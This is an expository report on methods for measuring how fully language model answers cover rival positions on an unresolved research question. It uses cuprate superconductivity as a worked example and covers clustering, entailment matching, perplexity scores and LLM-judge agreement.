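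Researchers who measure variety form the same kind of groups but interpret the result in the opposite way. High entropy is a warning when a question has a known answer but might be welcome when the question is unresolved, though entropy alone is not enough to determine whether it is. A model that names superexchange in half its answers and spin fluctuations in the other half has an entropy of 0.69, whether it is guessing or has learned from its training data that physicists disagree. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) describe such measures as indicators of semantic diversity, because varied answers need not be wrong and a model can be confidently wrong.

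### Effective groups and sample completeness

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Dustin Wright and colleagues adapted the method to measure the variety of claims that models make about a topic. Counting groups would give a claim that appears once as much weight as one that appears a thousand times. Entropy takes frequency into account, but its scale is logarithmic, so an entropy of 2 does not mean twice as much variety as an entropy of 1. The researchers therefore used Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat. It is the exponential of the entropy:

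$$D = e^{H}$$

If three groups have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.04, and *D* = e^1.04 = 2.83. The sample is as varied as one with 2.83 equally common groups. Three equal shares would give 3. Shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would give 1.48, because nearly all the claims are in one group. If one model has twice the *D* of another, its claims are twice as varied in this sense.

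*D* also depends on how much of a model's repertoire the sample has captured. A repetitive model soon runs out of new claims, while a varied one keeps producing them, so giving both the same number of prompts understates the difference between them. To correct for this, the researchers used an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao and the ecologist Lou Jost. It uses the number of claims *n*, the number of groups seen exactly once *f*₁ and the number seen exactly twice *f*₂:

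$$\text{Sample completeness} = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,f_1^2}{n\,\bigl((n-1)\,f_1 + 2\,f_2\bigr)}$$

Many groups seen only once suggest many more that have not turned up yet. If a sample of 20 claims has four groups seen once and two seen twice, its completeness is 1 − (19 × 4²)/(20 × (19 × 4 + 2 × 2)) = 1 − 304/1600 = 0.81. This means about 81 per cent of the claims the model would make belong to groups already in the sample. The researchers estimated this figure for every model on a topic, then discarded claims at random from the more complete samples until all matched the least complete one.

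Ecologists call completeness "coverage", and so does *What and Whose Knowledge?*, but in this report coverage means the share of positions on a reference list that the answers name. Suppose an assistant names only superexchange in 20 answers out of 20. No group appears only once, so the completeness is 1.00. Against the list of nine mechanisms, the coverage is 1/9 = 0.11. High completeness means that more sampling from that model with those prompts would reveal little that is new. It doesn't measure how many of the field's positions the answers include.

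Low completeness is also common, because evaluators often sample only about ten answers. McCabe and colleagues calculated that if the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, ten answers should on average miss at least one group when there are more than four. One correction multiplies the number of groups seen, *k*, by *n*/(*n* − *f*₁), where *n* is the number of answers and *f*₁ is the number of groups seen only once. If ten answers fall into four groups, two of them seen once, the estimate is 4 × 10/8 = 5, which suggests that one group has yet to appear. The formula divides by zero when every answer has its own group, so McCabe and colleagues combined it with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. For five small models and four sets of questions, this combined correction brought entropies calculated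 from ten answers closer to those calculated from 100.

That correction depends on the grouping being right. If the entailment model misses paraphrases, it splits one meaning into several groups, and the estimate can be too high. The error is hard to notice because a paraphrase in its own group looks just like a rare idea.

### What 70 million claims showed

*What and Whose Knowledge?* covered 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. The researchers combined 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, with 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, renewable energy, free speech and the Berlin Wall. The models produced 1.7 million responses, which another language model split into 70 million claims.

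The collection was too large to test every pair, so the program compared each claim only with the six most similar earlier ones. It measured similarity with an embedding model, which converts sentences into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. In a trial that compared each claim with ten earlier ones, 98.4 per cent of the matches were among the six most similar. Similarity is useful for making this shortlist but not for deciding whether one claim entails another, because a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and a sentence denying it had a similarity of 0.94 out of 1. The researchers made that decision with DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to detect entailment. It ran about 744 million tests, which they estimated would have cost $44,640 with GPT-5.

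Variety increased over time in every family of models except Qwen. GPT-5 was the most varied, averaging 2,621 effective groups per topic, more than five times the figure for GPT-4o, released a year earlier. But the first 40 web pages from a Google search for each topic averaged 3,110, 18.7 per cent more than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results were often a less complete sample than the models' answers and the researchers could not fully correct for that.

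Giving a model web pages to consult before it answered raised its variety by about 657 effective groups, from an average of 940. For topics connected with a particular country, the pages helped more when the search results for that country were varied (correlation 0.73). Small models had about 219 more effective groups than medium-sized ones, and large models had 186 fewer. The researchers suspect that large models repeat the same claims because they memorise more of their training text.

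These figures measure the variety of claims, not the number of positions. No topic has 2,621 rival positions, and the most frequent groups contained broad, familiar facts. A model could raise its score by adding names and dates while still giving only one explanation of a disputed phenomenon. The method also does not check whether claims are true, so some of the web's lead may consist of errors. The growth in variety is encouraging about the range of information in models' answers, but it is weak evidence that newer models present more sides of a scientific dispute.

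To check the groups, the researchers had two people rate 100 of them from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated at only 0.44, so a third person helped settle disagreements. A judge whose ratings correlated at 0.68 with the settled ones then rated 15,000 samples, giving an average of 4.17. The judge also found that 13.79 per cent of the ungrouped claims it examined belonged in a group. Grouping by similarity alone left out only 0.4 per cent, but the average rating fell to 3.48 because the groups mixed more unrelated claims.

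A high rating does not guarantee that the answers in a group take the same research position. The rating measured whether the texts in a group had at least one piece of information in common, and a group earned the top score of 5 if all of them did. For example, "Superexchange, not crystal vibration, binds the pairs" and "Plasmons, not crystal vibrations, bind the pairs" state rival theories, but a group containing both could score 5 because both rule out vibrations.

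### Variety over many answers and range within one

A person usually reads one answer, but clustering pools many. Suppose two assistants each answer the cuprate question ten times. Assistant A presents one mechanism per answer, covering five mechanisms twice each. Assistant B presents the same four mechanisms in every answer. The evaluator keeps only the claims that name a mechanism.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
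|---|---|---|
| Effective groups over ten answers | 5 | 4 |
| Coverage of the ten answers combined | 5/9 = 0.56 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Coverage of a single answer | 1/9 = 0.11 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

Clustering ranks A above B, but someone who asks only once learns far more from B. Variety across many answers is closer to what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism, and range within one answer is closer to what they call Overton pluralism. The pooled figure still matters when many people use the same assistant, because people who ask A can discover the dispute by comparing their answers, while people who ask B will all miss the same five mechanisms.

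Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, show how much the pooled figure depends on the way people ask. They had ten models write about or name well-known members of six professions, and collected the responses in four ways:

- repeating the same prompt in separate conversations
- repeating it in new conversations with a growing list of names to avoid
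- asking for a different person in follow-up messages
- asking for ten responses at once

Ten repetitions of the same prompt produced an average of 2.9 different valid names. Listing the names to avoid raised this to 7.8, and follow-up messages raised it to 8.2. Asking for ten names at once helped, but less. Making word choice more random had little effect, and in one example the prose changed but the chemist was still Antoine Lavoisier.

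The models gave only a small share of the possible answers. When Kirsten and colleagues repeatedly asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, every answer used Euclid's, although mathematicians have published at least 200. Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking for all 100 of its short articles about a physicist. All ten models together named 70 physicists, about 6 per cent of the 1,077 on Wikipedia's list. The researchers needed that outside list to calculate the percentage, because clustering alone would not have shown that about a thousand names were missing.

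These results do not show that models misrepresent open questions. Someone who asks for an article about a physicist wants only one physicist, so an article about Hawking is complete. But an answer about the cuprates has room for all nine mechanisms, so identical answers are a problem only if each of them is narrow. The effect of asking again does carry over to open questions. An assistant that mentions only superexchange may be able to name other mechanisms when asked "What other explanations do physicists defend?", so an evaluator should report which way of asking produced a score. Pressing a model for more can also produce invalid answers. When the small model Qwen 2.5 was given the growing list of names to avoid, 71 per cent of the names it produced were invalid, and it offered Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

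Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined whether one answer can cover what would otherwise be spread across many. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with aligned models, which have been trained further to be helpful assistants. On 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, they found, as earlier research had, that this further training makes a model's answers more alike. The average vocabulary overlap between two answers from the same model was 0.17 for the base version of Llama 2 and 0.36 for the aligned version.

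But the aligned model's answers were also about eleven times as long, and the extra text contained much of what the base model had spread over several answers. GPT-4 classified five answers per question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the aligned model's were much more often "both". On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, the researchers found little useful material that the base model had included and the aligned model had left out. The base answers that differed most from the aligned ones tended to be unhelpful ones, such as a block of code in reply to an ordinary question.

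So answers can vary less from one to the next while each covers a wider range, and an evaluator who only counts groups may mistake an improvement for a loss. It is uncertain how far this applies to research questions. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 did most of the grading. Presenting two sides can cover a yes-or-no question, but in the cuprate debate it omits seven of the nine mechanisms. Lake and colleagues also note that their comparison cannot reveal information missing from the base model. If neither version of a model mentions plasmons, training has not suppressed them, but the reader still doesn't learn about them.

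### Why research positions are hard to group

Grouping works best on short, definite answers. Research positions are often vague, conditional or closely related, and each of these can change the number of groups.

A vague claim can merge two rival positions into one group. True mutual entailment is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. An entailment model's decisions may not be transitive. The model might label "Magnetism binds the pairs" as equivalent to both "Spin fluctuations bind the pairs" and "Superexchange binds the pairs", while correctly labeling the two specific claims as not equivalent. If the vague claim is processed first, both specific claims join its group and the count is one. If it is processed last, the specific claims already have their own groups and the count is two.

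If the vague claim comes between the two specific ones, the result depends on the program. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only the first member of a group, so the superexchange claim would not match the spin-fluctuation claim and would start its own group. The program in *What and Whose Knowledge?* compares a new claim with the most similar earlier claims, so the superexchange claim would match the vague one and join its group. That program splits only groups with more than 100 members, which a sample of ten or twenty answers will never produce. An evaluator can shuffle the claims and repeat the grouping to see whether the number of groups changes.

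Loosening the test makes such mergers more likely. When Farquhar and colleagues applied their method to biographies, their entailment model missed some matches, so they treated two statements as the same if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This is sensible when one statement about a person's career is just more detailed than another. But for interpretations of quantum mechanics, it would merge QBism with the general view that quantum states represent information, because QBism entails that view. Relational quantum mechanics could then join the same group for the same reason.

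Hedged claims cause the opposite error. "Superexchange is the main cause", "Superexchange is probably the main cause" and "Superexchange may be the main cause" commit the speaker to different things, so a strict test puts them in separate groups. If these statements make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of an assistant's claims, the effective number of groups is 2.80, although the assistant has named only one mechanism. Something similar happened with a question about when a television service was launched. One answer gave only the year and others gave the full date, and the program of Farquhar and colleagues treated the difference as a sign that the model was making things up.

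Conditional claims can also add groups that match no view in the debate. "If electrons interact weakly, repulsion alone can pair them" is not a position on the cuprates, where electrons interact strongly, but a program might count it as one. If the splitting step drops the "if", it produces a claim that the assistant never made.

The splitting step can also lose positions. *What and Whose Knowledge?* tried three instructions for extracting claims and chose the one with the most accurate results, although that one missed an average of 0.25 claims per three-sentence passage and another missed only 0.06. That choice was reasonable for a study that later discarded many claims at random. But an answer may give a minority theory only one sentence, and if the program misses that sentence, it loses the position.

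Rival positions also tend to share premises. Supporters of superexchange and of spin fluctuations agree, among other things, that cuprates are layered, that they are close to being magnetic, and that vibrations are too weak. Suppose one assistant always makes the same nine background claims and then names superexchange. Its ten groups are equally common, so *D* is 10. A second assistant makes the same nine claims but names superexchange half the time and spin fluctuations the other half. It presents twice as many positions, yet *D* rises only to 10.72, because nine of every ten claims are still the shared ones.

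Discarding the claims that both sides accept, before grouping the rest, fixes this. Without the nine premises, the first assistant has a *D* of 1 and the second a *D* of 2. But someone who understands the dispute has to identify those claims, or check a model's attempt to do so, so the method saves less effort.

### Positions that no model mentions

Even perfect grouping cannot reveal a position that no answer mentions. Excluding earlier answers, as Kirsten and her co-authors did, can bring out positions that the model can produce but usually omits, though not positions that were absent from the training data.

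Pooling several models adds only limited coverage. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* compared five models with people on creative tasks, using embeddings to decide whether a model's response closely matched a human one. When people suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, the models' responses closely matched an average of 35 per cent of the suggestions, while an equally large sample from other people matched 89 per cent. Each additional model matched fewer new human responses than the one before, and all the models together still matched fewer than the second group of people did.

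The researchers could see the gap only because they had human responses to compare with. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* similarly extracts perspectives from book reviews by people and by models to find which ones the models leave out. PluralEval clusters people's comments instead of the model's answers, and other researchers cluster people by their votes. For the cuprates, the comparison material would have to come from physicists or their papers, and an evaluator who sorted it into distinct views would already have made a reference list.

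## How is an answer checked against a written list?

An evaluator decides whether the answer presents each position on the reference list. The coverage score depends heavily on what the evaluator accepts as a match. Some researchers look for a single sentence that entails the position. Others measure how well a model predicts a reference text after reading the answer, or ask a language model to read the whole answer and judge whether it presents the position.

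### Looking for one sentence

In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues tested whether a system of several language models gives answers that reflect more values than an ordinary model's. In their system, a large model summarises comments from six smaller ones, which were trained on news and social media of different political leanings. They took 3,132 situations, such as taking down the website 4chan, from a dataset that lists the values at stake in each (free speech, for example) and explains how each value bears on the situation. These explanations served as the reference list.

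An entailment model compared the sentences of each answer with each explanation and labelled every pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the answer has sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and *e* is an explanation, the rule is

$$\text{match}(e) = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{entailment is the most probable label for } s_i \text{ and } e\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so one qualifying sentence is enough for a match. Coverage is the share of explanations with a match, averaged over the situations.

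A sentence in an answer matches a list entry if it entails the entry, even if the entry does not entail the sentence. This suits a written list better than mutual entailment, because answers are often more specific than the list. For instance, a sentence that describes QBism matches the broader epistemic view of quantum mechanics.

The rule misses a position that the answer spreads over several sentences. Suppose an answer contains this passage:

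> Electrons on neighbouring atoms can hop more freely when their spins point in opposite directions. This produces an attraction between them, which binds the pairs in the cuprates.

The position scores 0 because no single sentence entails "Superexchange binds the electron pairs in the cuprates", although a physicist would recognise superexchange in the answer at once. The first sentence omits the pairs, the second leaves "this" undefined, and the third omits the source of the attraction. An answer that stated only the quoted claim, with no explanation, would score 1.

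An entailment check can also miss a position that the answer reports without asserting. The sentence "Anderson argued that superexchange binds the pairs" does not entail the list entry "Superexchange binds the pairs", since Anderson may have been wrong. A good answer to an unresolved question contains many such sentences, because it attributes the rival views to their supporters and does not assert them all. An evaluator can avoid the problem by wording each list entry as a report, such as "Some physicists hold that superexchange binds the pairs".

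The result also depends on the entailment model. The version of Feng and colleagues' system built on ChatGPT covered 29 per cent of the values when checked with a model trained for fact-checking, and 55 per cent when checked with another model, WANLI. The system beat the alternatives under both checks, but the best version of it changed. The ChatGPT version scored higher with the fact-checking model, while a version built on a base model with no training as an assistant scored higher with WANLI, at 65 per cent.

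Showing the entailment model the whole text at once should help it find scattered positions, but in one test it still seems to have missed most of the positions that people found. Chen and Choi (2024) ran this test in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, using 542 pairs of a short web passage and a perspective on a contested question, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. People found the perspective in the passage in 16.8 per cent of the pairs, or about 91. The model found it in 7.2 per cent, or about 39, and the published figures imply that people had also found it in only about 25 of those.

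The matching rule was 85.2 per cent accurate, the same as a second person who labelled some of the pairs. Most of the pairs were not matches, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 83.2 per cent of the time. Most answers to research questions also omit most of the list, so an evaluator testing a matching rule should measure the share of true matches it finds as well as its accuracy.

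### Measuring how predictable the reference text becomes

*DebateQA*, the collection of debatable questions by Xu and colleagues, includes a score that doesn't require yes-or-no decisions about positions. To build the reference texts, the researchers gathered three to five web pages per question, mostly from domains such as .edu, .gov and .org. GPT-4 extracted points of view from these pages and wrote a long explanation of each. Three people checked the explanations, and the researchers removed 767 that at least two of the three had found substandard. The researchers used 1,000 of the 2,941 questions to test models.

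The score, called Perspective Diversity, rests on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If *A* is the answer under test, followed by the instruction "Please restate", and a partial answer consists of *N* words or pieces of words *y*₁ to *y*_N, then

$$\text{PPL}(PA \mid A) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln P(y_j \mid A, y_{<j})\right) \qquad \text{Perspective Diversity} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{PPL}(PA_i \mid A)$$

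Here *P* is the probability that a small language model gives each word after reading *A* and the earlier words of the partial answer. Suppose a partial answer has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 after reading an answer that discusses the same view. Their product is 0.0625, so the perplexity is 0.0625^(−1/3) = 2.52, as if each word were one of about two and a half equally likely options. After an answer that never mentions the view, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, which gives a perplexity of 12.6. A lower score is therefore better.

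The score measures the degree of overlap in content and wording, and a strong overlap with one position can make up for the absence of another. If an answer presents three positions adequately, the positions' perplexities might be 4, 4 and 4. If another answer presents two of them in detail and omits the third, the perplexities might be 2, 2 and 8. Both answers score 12, although only the first covers all three positions. The score also has no obvious way to detect that an answer denies a position. "Superexchange does not bind the pairs" would probably make most of the words in "Superexchange binds the pairs" easier to predict.

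To see whether people agreed with the score, Xu and colleagues collected 500 answers from five models to 100 questions and had three people compare them in pairs. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The score's ranking had a correlation of 0.825 with the people's ranking when GPT-2, a small model from 2019, made the predictions. Among several alternatives they tried, GPT-4o with a structured grading prompt reached 0.706, and GPT-4o counting the points of view in each answer reached 0.398.

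This is good agreement for such an inexpensive method. But BLEU, a formula from 2002 that counts shared sequences of words, reached 0.667, almost as high as the agreement for GPT-4o's grades. Overlap with the reference texts apparently predicts much of what people prefer, and a long answer has more chances to overlap. When the researchers controlled the length of the answers, models did better with longer ones. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank when all three had to write about the same amount. Longer answers often contain more positions, so some of this advantage is deserved, but the score does not show how much.

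The main test covered twelve models and used a small one, Qwen2 0.5B, to make the predictions. Scores ranged from 3.07 for GPT-4o to 6.56 for Qwen2 0.5B itself. The prompt's wording mattered about as much as the choice of model. On a sample of 200 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score improved from 4.63 to 2.35 when it was told that the question was debatable and asked for detail.

Xu and colleagues' other score, Dispute Awareness, is a judge's yes-or-no decision on whether the answer acknowledges the dispute. Three of the researchers labelled the 500 answers by hand for comparison. One judge, Phi-3 medium, agreed with these labels 80 per cent of the time, and another, Qwen2 1.5B, agreed 74 per cent of the time. About three quarters of the answers evidently acknowledged the dispute, so a judge that always chose yes would have agreed about as often as Qwen2 1.5B. A correlation that corrects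 for this was 0.45 for Phi-3 medium and only 0.09 for Qwen2 1.5B. The researchers used both judges for their main results, but the figures from Phi-3 medium deserve more trust.

For research questions, the reference texts need more attention than the formula. *DebateQA* includes the question of whether birth order influences personality. One partial answer is that it has no meaningful effect on the "Big Five" traits, another is that firstborns score higher on intelligence, and a third is that it has no effect on extraversion, emotional stability, agreeableness or conscientiousness. Those four traits are among the Big Five, so an answer that denies any effect on the Big Five will do well on two of the three. The claim about intelligence contradicts neither of them, so a psychologist could accept all three. Because they are not rival positions, an evaluator would have to rewrite them before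 using them as a reference list.

### Asking a language model to match positions

A language model can read a whole answer, follow an argument from one sentence to the next and apply written instructions about what counts as a match. In Chen and Choi's test, GPT-4 with one worked example found nearly 60 of the 91 matches and agreed with the reference labels about as well as the second person did. Other models were much less selective. Gemma 7B marked the perspective as present in 58.4 per cent of the pairs, more than three times as many as people did, whereas the entailment model missed most matches.

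*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, by Gagan Mundada and colleagues, describes PluralEval, which builds a list automatically and uses a language model to match answers against it. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities where people ask about economics, politics, or whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict.

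The program splits the comments in a thread into opinions that each make a single claim, groups those that express the same view, and summarises each group. The summaries form the reference list. A model under test then answers the question that started the thread, and a judge decides whether its answer entails each summary. The researchers report coverage (which they call recall), validity (which they call precision) and F1.

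Coverage fell when the user stated a belief, because the models tended to leave out opinions that contradicted it. A related experiment tested whether a model could tell which of two opinions had received more votes on Reddit. GPT-4.1 was right 77.4 per cent of the time when the prompt was neutral and 71.2 per cent when the user had expressed a bias. This experiment measured judgments of popularity, not coverage, but the drop suggests that a stated belief affects more than which opinions a model includes.

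This could matter a good deal for research questions. A student who writes "I'm fairly sure it's superexchange, but what causes pairing in the cuprates?" may receive fewer of the rival theories than one who asks without giving an opinion, although the first student needs them more. The threads concern economics, politics and personal conduct, so the effect may not be equally strong in physics. An evaluator can easily check by asking each question with and without a stated belief and comparing the coverage.

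One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the researchers counted the viewpoints covered across several generated answers, while a user normally sees only one. Average coverage per answer would be a better guide to what a user learns.

Another reviewer asked for evidence that the judge's matches were correct. Mundada and colleagues then had two people check 100 of its decisions, balanced between matches and non-matches. The judge agreed with people 80 per cent of the time. In most of the disagreements it was too lenient, accepting an opinion that was on the same topic as the listed one but subtly different. If half of the 100 decisions were matches and nearly all 20 errors were lenient, then close to 40 per cent of the matches were wrong. The same reviewer asked whether people see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. The researchers replied that this is difficult to test because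 raters would need to know all the viewpoints in the crowd to notice which were missing.

To adapt PluralEval to the cuprates, an evaluator would replace the Reddit comments with statements by physicists or passages from papers. Hedged, conditional and overlapping claims would be hard to split and group, as they are for clustering methods in general. People preferred PluralEval's groups to those of an existing method in 65.5 per cent of comparisons, which is evidence of an improvement but does not establish that each group is a distinct position.

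The judge's instruction can also change what counts as a match. In the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, a judge scores how well an answer represents a particular person's view. An answer that presents that view alongside three others might get a low score, because most of it does not reflect what the person thinks. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a modified instruction that gives credit for including the person's view within a broader answer. This rule is more sensible for measuring coverage, but it also favours the sort of answer the researchers had trained some of their models to write. Scores obtained with the two instructions are not comparable.

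### Overcounting, near misses and concessions

*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) separately tested some of the skills a judge needs. The researchers took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website that arranges debates into points for and against. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments, which produced 3,810 texts of about 100 words each. Because the researchers knew which opinion each text came from, they could score models without further labelling. They gave twelve models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 three tasks with 500 examples each, and gave people the same tasks.

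| Task | People | Best model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a paragraph | 44.0% | 36.2% (QwQ-32B) | 29.2% |
| Match a text to the opinion it came from | 90.6% | 85.4% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) | 74.8% |
| Say which side a mixed paragraph favours | 85.6% | 76.4% (GPT-4o) | 76.4% |

In the counting task, the models usually gave too high a number. On the 47 paragraphs that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5 per cent of their answers were too high and 24.6 per cent were too low. One paragraph contained eight texts but expressed only four opinions, because four of the texts said in different ways that schools enforce conformity at the expense of students' mental health. People gave the exact number less than half the time, so stronger models may not remove the difficulty entirely. An evaluator should therefore have the judge check the answer for each position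 on the reference list in turn, so that repetition cannot raise coverage.

Checking an answer against a list requires the second skill, matching. The models usually identified the correct side of the debate but sometimes chose the wrong opinion on that side. One of the smaller models picked an opinion on the correct side 89.4 per cent of the time, but the correct opinion only 66.0 per cent. For example, one text described how trophy hunting raises money for conservation and for local communities. The task accepted only the opinion about conservation, which was easy to confuse with the opinion that hunting benefits local communities because the text supports both.

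These opinions are arguments for or against a proposal, so they are not quite positions in the sense used here, but a judge is likely to confuse scientific theories in the same way. Theories based on spin fluctuations, superexchange and spin liquids all involve magnetism and electron repulsion, and all rule out crystal vibrations as the main cause. A judge that recognises only these shared features will accept an answer about one theory as a match for the other two. It helps to include in each list entry what distinguishes the position from its nearest rivals, such as "The spins stay disordered even at very low temperatures, and this state gives rise to the pairs".

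In the third task, the models tended to mistake a conceded point for the conclusion. People often concede a point to the other side before arguing against that side, as in "Legal cannabis carries health risks, but prohibition does more harm". Of the 34 paragraphs that all the models misread, 20 contained a concession followed by a rebuttal.

Answers to research questions have this structure whenever they mention a theory only to dismiss it. An example is "Although some physicists favour spin fluctuations, superexchange explains the data better." A judge that misreads the concession may conclude that the answer favours spin fluctuations. This error would not affect the measurement of coverage, because the sentence mentions both theories, but it would matter if the evaluator also wanted to know which theory the answer favours.

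It is harder to decide whether a dismissed theory counts as present. Rejecting every dismissed position would penalise an essay that sets out a theory fairly and then argues against it, even though its readers learn what the theory says. But if every mention counted, an answer could get credit for calling spin fluctuations "an older idea that no longer convinces anyone", which gives readers only a name and a false claim about the field. The judge should therefore answer two separate questions for each position: how fully the answer presents it, and whether the answer endorses it, rejects it or leaves it open.

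### One answer, two scores

The gap between strict and lenient matching is easiest to see in a single case. Suppose an assistant gives this answer when asked what binds the electron pairs in the cuprates:

> Physicists still debate this. Many think that antiferromagnetic fluctuations bind the pairs, because the cuprates superconduct under conditions close to those in which they are magnetic. Others argue that repulsion between electrons is enough on its own. Crystal vibrations, which bind the pairs in ordinary metals, are too weak. Philip Anderson suggested superexchange soon after the discovery. Experiments have also revealed charge density waves, and in some cuprates the electrons favour one direction in the crystal.

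The reference list is the nine mechanisms that Cheng and colleagues drew from the literature. It is used here unedited, although a list for the cuprates would need editing. Under the strict rule, a mechanism counts only if the answer says that someone considers it a cause of pairing in the cuprates. Under the lenient rule, it counts if the answer mentions the mechanism or something closely associated with it.

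| Position | What the answer says | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiferromagnetic fluctuations | Many physicists think they bind the pairs | yes | yes |
| Pure electron correlation | Others think repulsion is enough | yes | yes |
| Crystal vibrations | They are too weak | no | yes |
| Spin liquids | Anderson suggested superexchange | no | yes |
| Charge density waves | Experiments have revealed them | no | yes |
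| Nematic fluctuations | The electrons can favour one direction | no | yes |
| Bipolarons | Nothing | no | no |
| Ferromagnetic fluctuations | Nothing | no | no |
| Plasmons | Nothing | no | no |
| **Coverage** | | **2/9 = 0.22** | **6/9 = 0.67** |

The lenient score is three times the strict one. The largest part of the difference comes from the answer's last sentence, which reports two pieces of evidence but connects neither to pairing. A student who relied on this answer would not know that anyone regards charge density waves or nematic fluctuations as the cause of pairing.

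Strict matching also involves judgment. The answer attributes a theory to Anderson, which the list includes under spin liquids, but this does not count under the strict rule because the answer does not mention disordered spins. If the list entry read "Spin liquids, including Anderson's superexchange theory", it would count, and coverage would rise to 3/9 = 0.33. The one-sentence rule from *Modular Pluralism* might give less than 0.22, since "Others argue that repulsion between electrons is enough on its own" does not specify what the repulsion is enough for.

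Leniency also raises validity. A strict evaluator would find three positions in the answer: antiferromagnetic fluctuations, repulsion and superexchange. Two of them match the list, so validity is 2/3 = 0.67. A lenient evaluator would find six positions, all on the list, and give a validity of 1.00.

A lenient judge can reverse a ranking even if it applies the same standard to every model, because it gives the most undeserved credit to answers that touch on many related topics. Mundada and colleagues argued otherwise when they reported their judge's errors, saying that comparisons between models were unaffected because the judge treated all models alike. Suppose a second assistant clearly states that physicists attribute the pairing to antiferromagnetic fluctuations, plasmons or bipolarons, and mentions nothing else. Its coverage is 3/9 = 0.33 under both rules. It ranks above the first assistant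 under the strict rule (0.33 against 0.22) but below it under the lenient rule (0.33 against 0.67).

### Grades of presence

Much of the disagreement between strict and lenient rules comes from forcing a yes or a no onto positions that an answer presents to different degrees. An evaluator could instead record how fully the answer presents each one, using three grades:

- **Named:** the answer mentions the mechanism, or the phenomenon it is based on, but does not say that anyone considers it a cause of pairing.
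- **Stated:** the answer says that someone considers the mechanism a cause of pairing, clearly enough for a reader to distinguish it from its rivals.
- **Supported:** the answer also gives the best reason that supporters have for holding the position.

The invented answer at least names six positions, at least states two and supports one. It supports antiferromagnetic fluctuations by explaining that the cuprates superconduct close to the conditions under which they are magnetic. It states that repulsion is sufficient but gives no reason. Coverage is therefore 0.67, 0.22 or 0.11, depending on the grade that the evaluator requires. Reporting all three figures shows that the answer names most of the positions but states or supports few of them.

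The highest grade is useful because a list of one-line claims can satisfy even a strict rule. An answer that briefly attributed a different cause of pairing to each of nine groups of physicists would have coverage of 1.00 at the second grade and 0 at the third. A newcomer would learn from it what the candidate causes are, but not why anyone believes in them. That may be enough for a quick overview, but someone choosing what to work on needs the reasons.

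To apply this grade, the evaluator has to store the best reason for each position, preferably one written by a supporter. An opponent might choose a reason that is easy to refute, and a judge without a stored reason might accept any reason. The evaluator should attach the reason to the position's entry, like the explanations in *DebateQA*, rather than list it as a separate entry.

Combining the grades into one number would hide whether an answer leaves out positions or states them without giving reasons. Suppose an evaluator gives a named position one third of a point, a stated position two thirds and a supported position a full point. The answer with nine one-line claims, none of them supported, scores (9 × 2/3)/9 = 0.67. An answer that supports six positions and omits the other three also scores 6/9 = 0.67.

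Finer grades also give people more to disagree about. Chen and Choi measured how well two people agreed on whether a passage contained a perspective, yes or no. Their agreement was only 0.56 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a position is stated or merely named will sometimes be harder. Before relying on the grades, an evaluator should have two specialists grade the same few dozen answers, then rewrite the definitions or list entries that often lead them to disagree.

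## How well does a language-model judge agree with people?

Grading answers by hand is slow, so most evaluators use a language model as the judge and compare a sample of its decisions with people's. The measure of agreement they choose considerably affects how reliable the judge appears.

### Percent agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the share of decisions on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. When matches are rare, a judge can score high by always answering "no". If a physicist finds 20 matches among 100 pairs of an answer and a listed position, such a judge agrees with her on the other 80.

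Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ is the share that chance would produce, given how often each side says yes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that always says "no" has a *p*ₑ of 0.80, so its kappa is 0. Suppose another judge also finds 20 matches, 15 of them the same as the physicist's. This judge and the physicist agree on those 15 and on 75 non-matches, or 90 per cent of the pairs. Agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69. PluralEval's 80 per cent agreement, on a sample split evenly between matches and non-matches, gives a kappa of 0.60.

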